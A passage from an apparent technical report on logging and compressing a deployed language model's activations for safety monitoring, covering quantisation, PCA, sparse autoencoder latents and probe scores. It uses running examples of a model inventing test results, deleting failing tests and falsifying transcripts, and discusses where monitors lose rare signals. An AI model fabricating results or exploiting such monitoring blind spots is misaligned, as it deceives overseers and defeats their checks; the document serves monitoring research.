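The retraining test needs reference points because training an SAE twice on the same data can give different dictionaries. With identical bytes and the same random seed, 100% of latents reappeared, which is the ceiling. With a different seed and no compression, 23.0% reappeared on GPT-2. Yeung treats that as the floor, and a format that scores below it loses more latents than changing the seed does.

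| Format (GPT-2 small, layer 6) | Bytes per token | Frozen SAE: average correlation | Retrained SAE: latents re-found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 32-bit numbers, same seed | 3,072 | 1 | 100% |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 1,536 | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| 8-bit, standardised and rotated | 772 | 0.999 | 53.8% |
| 4-bit, standardised | 388 | 0.985 | 38.0% |
| Original 32-bit numbers, new seed | 3,072 | not applicable | 23.0% |
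| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 0.840 | 15.6% |
| PCA, 256 dimensions | 512 | 0.810 | 7.8% |
| Random projection, 256 dimensions | 512 | 0.580 | 2.8% |

Most of the loss behind the 60.6% for fp16 comes from the instability of training. When Yeung changed one value in a million by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow, the share fell to 70.5%. A tiny change to the first batch of training data left 64.7% of latents, while the same change halfway through training left 99.9%. Which latents the SAE learns seems to be determined early in training, and almost any disturbance before then leads to a different set.

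The 774 latents that recurred under every seed are therefore a better guide to what compression destroys. Fp16 kept 95.7% of them, 4-bit storage with standardising and a random rotation kept 88.8%, and plain 4-bit storage kept 58.9%. PCA kept 34.8% and random projection kept 16.3%. The rotation made no detectable difference to the overall share, so standardising alone is probably enough.

Plain 4-bit storage did even worse on Pythia. It kept 2.8% of latents at layer 8, where the floor was 15.7%, and 0.8% at layer 16, where the floor was 18.4%. Standardised and rotated 4-bit storage kept about 26% at both layers. Storing Pythia's activations in fp16 lost nothing, because the model had computed them in bf16 and fp16 could hold those values exactly. Similarly, if the model in the running example computes in bf16, a bf16 log is an exact copy, and a 4-bit log takes a quarter of the space.

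### Reading a compressed log and training on one

For a company with an activation log, the gap between the last two columns of that table matters more than any single figure. An existing detector can read heavily compressed vectors. After standardised 4-bit storage, the strengths of the frozen SAE's latents had an average correlation of 0.985 with their original values, but a new SAE trained on the same compressed data recovered only 38% of the latents.

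Training a probe is much less sensitive to compression than training a dictionary. Yeung trained linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Probes trained on standardised and rotated 4-bit activations had accuracy within about 0.1 percentage points of those trained on the original activations. With plain 4-bit storage, accuracy fell by 6.1 points for sentiment and 5.5 for topics. PCA lowered accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.6 points, but the probes learned quite different directions. Their cosine similarity to the original probes was about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 between two probes trained on different samples of uncompressed data.

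He also tested steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. He computed each vector as the difference between the average activations of two classes. Vectors from the standardised and rotated 4-bit store had almost exactly the same effect as vectors from the originals. Vectors from the plain 4-bit store failed on both tasks, and those from PCA passed on average.

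So a probe trained in June to detect invented test results should work on standardised 4-bit vectors from March. If staff want to use SAE latents, they should train one SAE and run it over both months, because latents from separate SAEs would be hard to match, with or without compression.

Both models in the study are tiny by current standards, and the standard training run covered only 33 million tokens, counting repeats. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion for each Gemma Scope SAE. With ten times the training, the floor set by a new seed rose to 42.3%. Standardised and rotated 4-bit storage reached 46.3%, so its lead over the floor shrank from 15 points to 4, while plain 4-bit storage stayed at about 16%. The detailed ranking holds for only one type of SAE. With the type that Gemma Scope uses, all the good formats came within a few points of the floor.

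A more serious limitation for rare behaviours is that Yeung counted only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens. Ten invented test results a day, each ten tokens long, make up 0.00001% of the example's traffic. A latent active only on those tokens would fall far below Yeung's cutoff, and nobody has shown how 4-bit storage affects latents that rare.

One alternative for training dictionaries is to keep full-precision vectors from a sample of the traffic, since SAE training can reuse a small store many times. But the sample may contain no trace of a rare behaviour. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ in each of $U$ independent draws, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* gives the chance that it is missing altogether as $(1-p)^U$. Suppose the sample is 20,000 whole conversations, or 20 million tokens. With ten invented test results in a million conversations, the chance that the sample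 contains none is

$$(1-0.00001)^{20{,}000} \approx 82\%.$$

The full log at 4 bits would still hold all ten cases.

### Random projection

The other way to shrink a vector is to keep fewer numbers. A random projection of a $d$-dimensional vector picks a $k$-dimensional subspace at random, stores the vector's $k$ coordinates in it, and rescales them by $\sqrt{d/k}$ so that lengths stay the same on average. The method needs no training data, so it doesn't favour common behaviours over rare ones.

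The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says how many dimensions are enough to preserve distances. In the version that Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove, a suitable projection keeps the squared distance between every pair of $n$ vectors to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ if

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}.$$

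They show that with this many dimensions, a random subspace distorts any given pair by more than that with probability at most $2/n^2$. There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that a random subspace fails for at least one pair is below 1, which means some subspace works for all of them.

A day of the running example's traffic gives a million vectors if the log keeps one mean per conversation. For a distortion of at most 20%,

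$$k \ge \frac{4 \times 13.8155}{0.02 - 0.00267} \approx 3{,}190.$$

That is 39% of the original 8,192 dimensions, or 6,380 bytes at 16 bits per number, which is more than the whole vector takes at 4 bits per number. For the billion vectors of a token-level log, the bound rises to about 4,780 dimensions. For a million vectors and 10% distortion, it is about 11,840, more than the model has. Larsen and Nelson's *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* shows that some sets of vectors need a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$, so no method could do much better in the worst case.

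If a company accepts a weaker guarantee that lets one pair in a thousand exceed 20% distortion, the same proof shows that about 880 dimensions are enough.

But preserving distances does not preserve everything a probe can use. Suppose noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the 8,192 dimensions, and a behaviour moves the activation by $5\sigma$ in one direction. Two ordinary vectors have an average squared distance of $2 \times 8{,}192\,\sigma^2 = 16{,}384\sigma^2$. The behaviour adds $25\sigma^2$, or 0.15%, so a guarantee of 20% gives almost no assurance that this shift is preserved.

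A linear probe on the full vector can exclude noise from every direction except the one it reads. If the classes are $5\sigma$ apart and the threshold is set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, the probe misses 2.8% of cases. A random projection to 3,190 dimensions reduces the separation by a factor of $\sqrt{3{,}190/8{,}192}$, to $3.1\sigma$, and the best linear probe then misses 49% at the same false-positive rate. Standardised 4-bit storage would raise the miss rate only from 2.8% to about 3.3%, if rounding errors act like independent noise. In real activations the noise differs between directions, so the loss from projection could be smaller or larger.

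### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses a sample of activations to find perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the sample varies along each. Keeping the first $k$ directions gives the smallest average squared error of any projection onto $k$ dimensions. In the running example, 512 components at 16 bits each would take 1,024 bytes per vector, or about 1 TB a day for one layer.

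PCA has the same difficulty with rare behaviours as the projection that Turgeman and Tirer learned from unlabelled data. If a behaviour occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and moves their activations by $\delta$ along some direction, it adds

$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. A very large shift of $10\sigma$ adds $9\sigma^2$ if one token in ten has it, and PCA will probably keep the direction. If only 100 tokens in a billion have it, it adds $0.00001\sigma^2$, and PCA ranks the direction as if the behaviour did not exist. The trace survives only if it happens to overlap with directions that vary a lot for other reasons.

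*The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) gives an extreme case in which PCA keeps more than 99.9999% of the variance, but the compressed vector $Z$ contains no information about the rare class $Y$, so $I(Y;Z) = 0$. The best classifier using $Z$ then always predicts that the class is absent, and is nearly always right because the class is rare. The proof assumes that the class depends only on the discarded coordinates and that these vary independently of the others. Real activations are unlikely to be that extreme, but the result means that a high share of retained variance is no evidence that a log has kept a particular rare behaviour.

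The same problem occurs in studies of gene activity in single cells. *Model-based dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA-seq using generalized bilinear models* describes a simulation with two common and two rare cell types that differ in only two of 1,000 genes. After some standard preprocessing methods, the first two principal components separated the common types from each other but did not distinguish the rare ones.

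Even a frequent signal can account for little of the variance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the hard one for about 5%, although the network used both in the same way. A judgement such as "the tool never ran" may be more like the hard feature, while the topic and language of a conversation are probably more like the easy one.

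This matters most for discovering new behaviours. When staff already know the behaviour, they can use labelled examples to check whether the components still reveal it, and a few dozen components were enough in several of the experiments on named properties. They can't run that check for a behaviour nobody has identified. If they cluster the compressed vectors, they will mostly find groups that differ in the ways ordinary traffic differs.

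Tembine proposes variants of PCA that give rare cases more weight. One needs labels for the rare class, so it can't help with behaviours nobody has named. Another needs no labels and gives extra weight to the vectors that PCA reconstructs worst. It would help only if the behaviour's vectors were among those, and when a model invents a test result, the vector may look ordinary apart from one small component. Tembine tested the variants on synthetic data and credit card fraud data, not on language models.

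A company could store 2,050 principal components at 16 bits in the 4,100 bytes that a standardised 4-bit vector takes. The 4-bit version has a small error in all 8,192 channels, while the PCA version has almost no error in 2,050 directions but loses the other 6,142. Yeung's results favour the 4-bit version, since his PCA store took more space than the standardised 4-bit one and kept about a fifth as many latents. PCA also did worse than plain 4-bit storage despite a smaller total error, so total error alone is a poor guide to what a log has lost.

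## Sparse autoencoder latents as the log

A compressed vector still contains thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret. A log of SAE latents lists only the latents active on each token, each with its index in the SAE's dictionary and its strength. If the company knows what the latents stand for, staff can read the log almost like a list of topics.

### The size of the code

One published SAE fits the running example exactly. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* reads layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers and 8,192-dimensional vectors. Goodfire gives an average of 121 active latents per token. The dictionary has 65,536 entries, or 2^16, so an index takes exactly 16 bits. If each strength also takes 16 bits, the size is

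$$121 \times (2 + 2) = 484 \text{ bytes per token.}$$

A billion tokens a day take 484 GB. The original vectors would take 34 times as much space, and standardised 4-bit vectors more than eight times as much. The log also needs a byte or two per token to record the number of active latents, which varies. The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about a million latents, need 20 bits per index.

The encoder adds little computation. It multiplies each activation by an 8,192 × 65,536 weight matrix, which takes about 1.1 billion operations. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations to process the same token.

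A company can shrink the code further by pooling it over each conversation, keeping only the highest strength that each latent reaches.

| What the log keeps | Per conversation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on every token | 484 KB | 484 GB |
| Highest strength of all 65,536 latents, 2 bytes each | 131 KB | 131 GB |
| Highest strength of the latents that fired, 4 bytes each | 20 KB | 20 GB |
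| One bit per latent: fired or not | 8.2 KB | 8.2 GB |

The third row assumes that 5,000 different latents fire in a conversation, but the true number depends on how often latents recur. The list takes less space than the full array as long as fewer than 32,768 different latents fire. The option in the last row takes about twice as much space as the text.

Latents are also quick to search. Staff can index the log by latent, listing the places where each one fired. At a billion tokens a day, a latent that is active on one token in 100,000 adds 10,000 entries to the index daily, and a query about that latent can read only those entries.

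### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs suit discovery, and their argument depends on whether the concept is an input to the task or an output. Staff who count invented test results supply the concept themselves and run a detector for it. If they instead ask what has changed in the model's behaviour since March, the concept is what they hope to find.

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't name it in advance as the answer, even if the concept is familiar. For instance, nobody in the example company knew to look for cases of deleting a failing test, though everyone there understands what that means.

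Peng and colleagues sort the published results by this distinction. Among the negative results, they cite a benchmark of 500 concepts on which four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than SAE latents did. The positive results include studies that used SAEs to propose what makes readers click on a headline, or to describe what a model represents while it adds numbers. They also acknowledge increasingly positive results for known concepts, especially when comparisons account for cost.

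The distinction is helpful, but a company has to do both kinds of task. Once staff discover that the model deletes failing tests, they will want to know how often it does so, and measuring that takes the concept as an input.

### What SAE embeddings have found

The most direct evidence for discovery comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B, ran Goodfire's SAE on layer 50, and took each latent's maximum over the text. They call the result an SAE embedding, and it is the pooled code in the table's second row. A language model had labelled each latent from ten phrases that activated it and ten that did not. They tested the embeddings on four tasks.

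Latents make it simple to compare two sets of texts. One study calculated the share of texts in each set in which each latent fired, then picked the latents with the largest differences. A language model turned these into at most ten hypotheses, and another checked each hypothesis against every text. On 1,000 chat prompts, this method showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other frontier models. It also showed that telling Gemini 2.5 Flash it was being evaluated made structured thinking 19 percentage points more common in its answers to coding problems.

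In two baselines, a language model read pairs of responses and proposed differences directly. These baselines used roughly two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method across the three comparisons. The gap was largest when comparing many models (3.5 million tokens for the SAE method, against 25.3 and 27.5 million for the baselines), because the SAE method can reuse an embedding in every comparison. The SAE's hypotheses also had larger frequency differences on average.

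The second task was to find properties that occur together unexpectedly. The measure was normalised pointwise mutual information, which for latents $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which latent $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which both fire. The result is 1 if the two always fire together and 0 if they are independent. Jiang and colleagues ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". They planted ten artificial texts, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the planted correlations, while a language model that read the texts found them only in some shuffles of the data.

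For clustering, they kept only the latents whose labels matched a chosen theme. Ordinary embeddings grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as money or time. The 500 latents closest to "step by step reasoning" grouped them by how the steps were explained. These groups were not especially clear-cut. A language model that sorted the texts using only the group descriptions agreed with 55–75% of the assignments in three reasoning groups and 42–98% in three subject groups.

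The last task was retrieving texts by property from six collections of 10,000. SAE embeddings generally matched or beat the other methods, and did best on model-related text similar to the SAE's training data. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE embedding returned a text in which a model repeated itself. This difference matters for a behaviour log because staff want to find conversations in which the model invented a result, rather than discussions of invented results.

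Two case studies combined these methods. In the first, Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each new generation gave more nuanced answers that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onward, the models also offered personalised follow-ups. The latents also suggested that newer models personify objects more when they play a character. To check this, they had GPT-4o generate 185 role-play prompts, and GPT-5 personified objects in almost every response.

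The second case study was a search for accidental habits in the training data of Tulu-3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the response. The cause was a set of answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to say this, and certain prompt features could trigger it even in coding problems. A language model searching the same data had not found the correlation.

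### How far this carries over to a log

These results are a good argument for using latents as a discovery code, but they concern common properties. Even the planted texts made up 1% of their collection, a thousand times the prevalence of invented test results in the running example. The correlation measure, NPMI, can miss a behaviour as rare as invented test results. If two latents each fire in 1,000 of a day's million conversations, and fire together only in the ten with invented results, their NPMI is 0.2, below the cutoff of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used on real data. To reach 0.6, each latent could fire in no more than 100 conversations a day.

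Comparing frequencies has a similar limit. Suppose the model begins deleting failing tests in 300 conversations a day. If the nearest latent already fires in 10,000 conversations a day for other reasons, the extra 300 raise its count by three standard deviations of chance variation. Even if ordinary traffic never changed, about 88 of 65,536 latents would rise by at least that much by chance on any given day. If a more specific latent usually fires in ten conversations a day, a rise to 310 would be obvious. Discovery therefore depends on whether the dictionary contains a latent close to the new behaviour.

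Staff also need to understand the latents. Reading 65,536 of them at one minute each would take 27 working weeks. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes finding the relevant latents as the main bottleneck and presents a map that groups them by the similarity of their labels. But labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one latent identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

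Readable latents may not reflect anything the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose latent directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a real component of the model's computation. This matters less for a log, which needs latents that fire in the right conversations, whether or not the model uses their directions. It also weakens Jiang and colleagues' findings less, because they checked their hypotheses against the texts.

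### The evidence against latents as detectors

Detection results are much less favourable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers 113 classification tasks, from spotting basketball players to judging grammar, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary probing methods, then added SAE probes to the candidates and checked whether test performance improved. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on validation in 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

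In a further experiment, SAE probes performed best on 2.2% of tasks when every method read only the last token. Their share rose to 19.6% when they used pooled codes, which took each latent's maximum over all tokens. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also read all tokens, through attention pooling, so much of the apparent benefit of latents had come from reading more of the text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a test closer to the work of a safety team in a 2025 collection of research notes. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests, including those hidden behind jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The test set used jailbreaks and sources absent from the training data. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999. The best single latent could not fit the training data, and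 probes on about 20 latents fitted it but did noticeably worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. They thought a few interpretable latents would capture the concept and ignore accidental patterns. After this result and similar ones elsewhere, their team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs as a tool.

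What a log keeps determines which of these numbers applies. If it keeps every active latent on a token, staff can decode them into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$ and train a linear probe on that. Smith and colleagues found that probing the reconstruction instead of the original lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the new data, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The loss on the new data is serious for rare behaviours, but far smaller than the loss from relying on one latent. Staff can't rebuild activations from a log that keeps only each latent's maximum over a conversation, because the maxima come from different tokens.

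The latents did help in preparing the experiment. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before training, so their linear probe also benefited from the SAE. Staff labelling conversations for a new probe could check their data in the same way.

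### Four ways to lose a behaviour

An SAE splits an activation into a part that the log keeps and a part that it discards:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The log doesn't store $\varepsilon$, so a false report and an honest one that differ only in that error get the same code. A company could store the length of $\varepsilon$ for each token in 2 bytes, or 2 GB a day, to mark where the dictionary fits badly. But the length would not show what was missing, and a small but important trace would barely change it.

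A behaviour may also have no latent of its own. Goodfire removed toxic features before releasing its SAE. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, and they think the removal may explain the gap. A company that used this SAE to look for abusive replies might therefore lack the latents it needed. Gaps can also come from the training data. Goodfire trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats released in 2023, before coding agents that run their own tests were common. The SAE probably has latents for software tests, but perhaps none for claiming to have run one.

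Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such gaps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes an artificial test in which the researchers knew the true features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Even when the dictionary covers a behaviour, it may split that behaviour among several latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. If the example company's dictionary had a similar latent for invented test results, a monthly count based on it would rise or fall with the share of English-speaking customers, even if the model's behaviour never changed.

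A related problem, called absorption, makes a general latent fail on particular cases. Suppose $d_1$ is a direction for announcing success and $d_2$ is one for software tests. The activations for a sentence that announces successful tests contain $d_1 + d_2$, and describing them takes two active latents. If the dictionary also has a latent that points along $d_1 + d_2$, one is enough. SAE training penalises active latents, so it tends to learn the combined latent, and the latent for announcing success does not activate on that sentence. Staff who searched for the general latent would find other announcements of success but miss those about tests. Jiang and colleagues name absorption among the weaknesses of their method. Smith and colleagues think a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has made substantial progress against it.

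The sparsity limit causes a different loss by setting weak strengths to zero. Suppose a flattering tone raises a latent's input by 0.2 standard deviations on all 1,000 tokens of a conversation, and the latent fires only when its input is three standard deviations above normal. It fires on about 1.3 tokens by chance in an ordinary conversation and on about 2.6 in the flattering one. That difference is roughly one standard deviation of chance variation, whereas the average over the full activations would show the same tone at 6.3 standard deviations. Some SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, so a latent can disappear from the log just because a token has many other strong ones.

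Allowing more latents to be active reduces this loss. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes, while dictionary size made little difference. A company with spare storage should therefore probably use it for more active latents before a larger dictionary. Doubling the average from 121 to 242 active latents per token would increase the log to 968 GB a day, still less than a quarter of the size of the standardised 4-bit log. The company would have to train or find an SAE with that many active latents, since it can't recover the missing latents from an existing code.

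### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies these dense latents, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Its results indicate that the activations themselves contain something present on a large share of tokens, so dense latents are not simply a fault of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues deleted the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

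Some of these latents have a clear role. One group tracks the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the text. Another group, near the end of the model, promotes next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Many of these latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes the two ends of one scale.

One group is a particular problem for counting because its latents seem to change meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair of latents in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by pushing the model's activations towards one latent or the other. They then used a language model to classify which latent's example passages the resulting text resembled more. For the best pairs, the classification was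 inconclusive in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same context, but in 53–80% when they came from other contexts.

If a latent like this fires in 500 conversations, those conversations may have nothing in common. Staff should leave such latents out of counts and clusters across conversations. They may still be useful within one conversation, where a switch from one latent of a pair to the other could mark a change of subject.

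Pooling makes all dense latents nearly useless. A latent that is active on 10% of tokens will fire at least once in practically every 1,000-token conversation, so a code that records only whether it fired will almost always contain a 1. Smith and colleagues found that a modified training penalty largely removes latents that fire this often and makes reconstruction slightly worse. The log would then have fewer near-constant entries, but given Sun and colleagues' results, the penalty may also push real information into other latents or into the reconstruction error.

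### Latents that carry over from earlier tokens

An ordinary SAE encodes every token separately, although a model's activations also reflect earlier tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that after a latent fires, later activations stay aligned with its direction for a while, even when the latent has stopped firing. The log then records zeros for that latent and loses some of the information that the activations still carry about earlier tokens.

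Their remedy gives each latent $j$ a running state $h_j$, a moving average of its strengths with a persistence $\lambda_j$ that training sets:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's ordinary strength at token $t$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the states. The state decays by half in about 69 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.99$, and in about 690 when $\lambda_j = 0.999$, the highest value allowed. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on two small models, most latents became fast and a few became slow. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs.

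They tested the slow latents on records of AI agents that had read planted instructions without obeying them. Gemma 2 2B read each record as an outside monitor, and at the end of the planted text a linear probe learned to recognise the injection. They applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Probes on ordinary SAE latents and on fast latents did best at the start but fell towards chance at later tokens, while the probe on the slowest 1% of latents kept a clearer signal.

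A company that stores the ordinary strengths $a_j^{(t)}$ on every token doesn't need to store the states, because it can calculate them later with the formula. The states are more useful in a log that keeps only some positions. The states of the slowest 1% of Luo and colleagues' 16,384 latents are 164 numbers, or 328 bytes at 16 bits each. Storing them at the end of each of the example's 50 sentences would take 16.4 GB a day, the same as one mean vector per conversation, and would also let the company see roughly when something happened.

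This evidence is promising but early. The monitor was a separate small model, so the test doesn't show that an agent's own activations hold the signal for as long. Slow latents are also harder to explain from the tokens they fire on, which makes them less convenient for discovery.

### When the dictionary or the model changes

An index such as 12,345 has meaning only within one dictionary, so the company must keep the SAE's weights and labels for as long as it keeps the log. The weights for Goodfire's SAE are a 4.3 GB file, which is tiny compared with the log.

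The company will eventually want a better dictionary, and its features will not simply be the old ones renumbered. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found this dependence on the seed in three models and several SAE designs. An older design that penalises the total strength of the latents was more stable than the current TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents. Yeung's figure of 23% for GPT-2 small used a different matching method but supports the same conclusion.

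Replacing the dictionary can change a latent's count in a way that looks like a change in the model's behaviour. Suppose the model invents 1,000 test results in March and another 1,000 in June, and a new dictionary replaces the old one in between. A latent in the old dictionary fires on 90% of the invented results, and the closest latent in the new dictionary fires on 60%. The count falls from 900 to 600, although the model has not changed.

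Mapping old latents to the new dictionary could repair part of the damage, though this suggestion rests on reasoning rather than published tests on logs. The company can encode the same sample of activations with both dictionaries and match the latents that fire on the same tokens. Where an old and a new latent match closely, the company can continue the old count with the new latent, correcting for the difference in recall. If Paulo and Belrose's figure is a guide, most latents will have no close match. For those, staff could train a small classifier on the sample to predict an old latent from the whole new code.

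Staff can also convert the old log by decoding each March record into its approximate activation $\hat{x}$ and encoding that with the new dictionary, so that March and June use the same indices. But the conversion can't recover the error that the old SAE discarded. If the new dictionary has a latent for invented test results and the old one had none, the converted March log may show few cases even if there were many. Staff would need to measure this effect on conversations encoded with both dictionaries before they trusted any trend across the change.

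A new model is a bigger problem, because the old decoder reconstructs the old model's activations, which the new SAE can't meaningfully encode. The company would have to run both models on the same transcripts to find out which latents correspond.

One way around the problem is to base long-term counts on a separate reader model's activations instead of the deployed model's. Jiang and colleagues could compare GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-5 because they used the same Llama model and SAE to read the output of both. A company could likewise freeze one reader model and its dictionary, then run every month's transcripts through them. Each index would then keep its meaning when the deployed model is updated. This requires an extra pass over the traffic and changes what can be learned from the log. The reader's activations can represent a reply's claim that the tests passed, but they can't show whether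 the model that wrote the reply had internally represented the error.

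## Probe scores as the log

In the running example, a token's SAE latents take 484 bytes, while a probe score takes 2. A company that runs probes on live traffic has already computed the scores, so keeping them takes less extra storage and computation than any other record of activations. But each score measures only one property, which someone had to choose before the traffic arrived.

### Four records from one probe

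A company can log the output of a probe at four levels of detail:

- the score at every token
- the highest score in each conversation, with the token position where it occurred
- a flag that shows whether the highest score passed a threshold
- the number of flags each day

Staff can compute each record from the one above it, but can't reverse the calculation. The table assumes 2 bytes per score and 4 bytes per position.

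| What the log keeps each day | One probe | 100 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Score at every token | 2 GB | 200 GB |
| Highest score per conversation, with its position | 6 MB | 0.6 GB |
| Highest score per conversation, without its position | 2 MB | 0.2 GB |
| One-bit flag per conversation | 125 KB | 12.5 MB |
| Daily count | 4 bytes | 400 bytes |

A hundred scores per conversation take a twentieth of the space of the text, so keeping flags instead would save a company almost nothing in storage costs. The log also needs to record which model, layer and probe produced each score. The weights of a linear probe take only about 16 KB, so the company can keep every version.

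### Why scores are worth more than flags

Whether a probe flags a transcript depends on the threshold the company was using at the time. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, ran transcripts from Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe on layer 27 to detect falsification. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts with a threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with a threshold set for 1%. A log of flags at the stricter setting would have lost two-thirds of the cases that the looser one caught. With a log of scores, staff could lower the threshold later.

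They will often need to, because the right threshold depends on the data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) evaluates its probes by AUROC partly because thresholds are not comparable between familiar and new data, or between two ways of training a probe.

Scores also allow staff to estimate prevalence without relying on a single threshold. If they still have the transcripts, they can sort conversations into bands by score and read a random sample from each. With $N_j$ of the $N$ conversations in band $j$, and $k_j$ true cases among the $n_j$ that staff read, the estimate is

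$$\hat\pi = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\cdot\frac{k_j}{n_j}.$$

Suppose staff read 200 conversations from each of three bands:

| Band | Conversations | True cases among 200 read | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 80 | 400 |
| Next highest | 9,000 | 10 | 450 |
| All others | 990,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 850 cases a day. If the company had kept only flags for the top 1,000, staff couldn't tell the second band from the third. A sample of 200 unflagged conversations would probably contain no true cases, and staff would miss the 450 cases. But even with scores, they can't assume that the lowest band is empty. To be 95% confident that it contains fewer than 100 cases, they would have to read about 30,000 conversations and find none.

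### A month of Claude traffic

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic that show how much a log of flags would omit. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran a shadow deployment, which means that their system scored live traffic without acting on the results. A linear probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every exchange. If its score passed a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored the exchange. The final score was

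$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the running example would have 55,000 escalated conversations a day and 500 flagged ones. A log of only the final flags would record a zero for the other 54,500 escalated conversations, just as it would for the 945,000 that the probe had passed. Staff could chart the flags and read the 500 flagged conversations, but they could not check whether a new kind of attack had been scoring just below the threshold, or whether one account had triggered 20 escalations without a flag.

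Storing the probe's score for every conversation would take 2 MB a day, and storing the second classifier's score for the escalated ones would take another 110 KB. With both scores, staff could try different weights and thresholds on old traffic, although conversations the probe never escalated would have no second score.

The 0.05% figure is not an estimate of how often people sought dangerous information. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, and a false-positive rate of 0.05% would be enough to produce all the flags.

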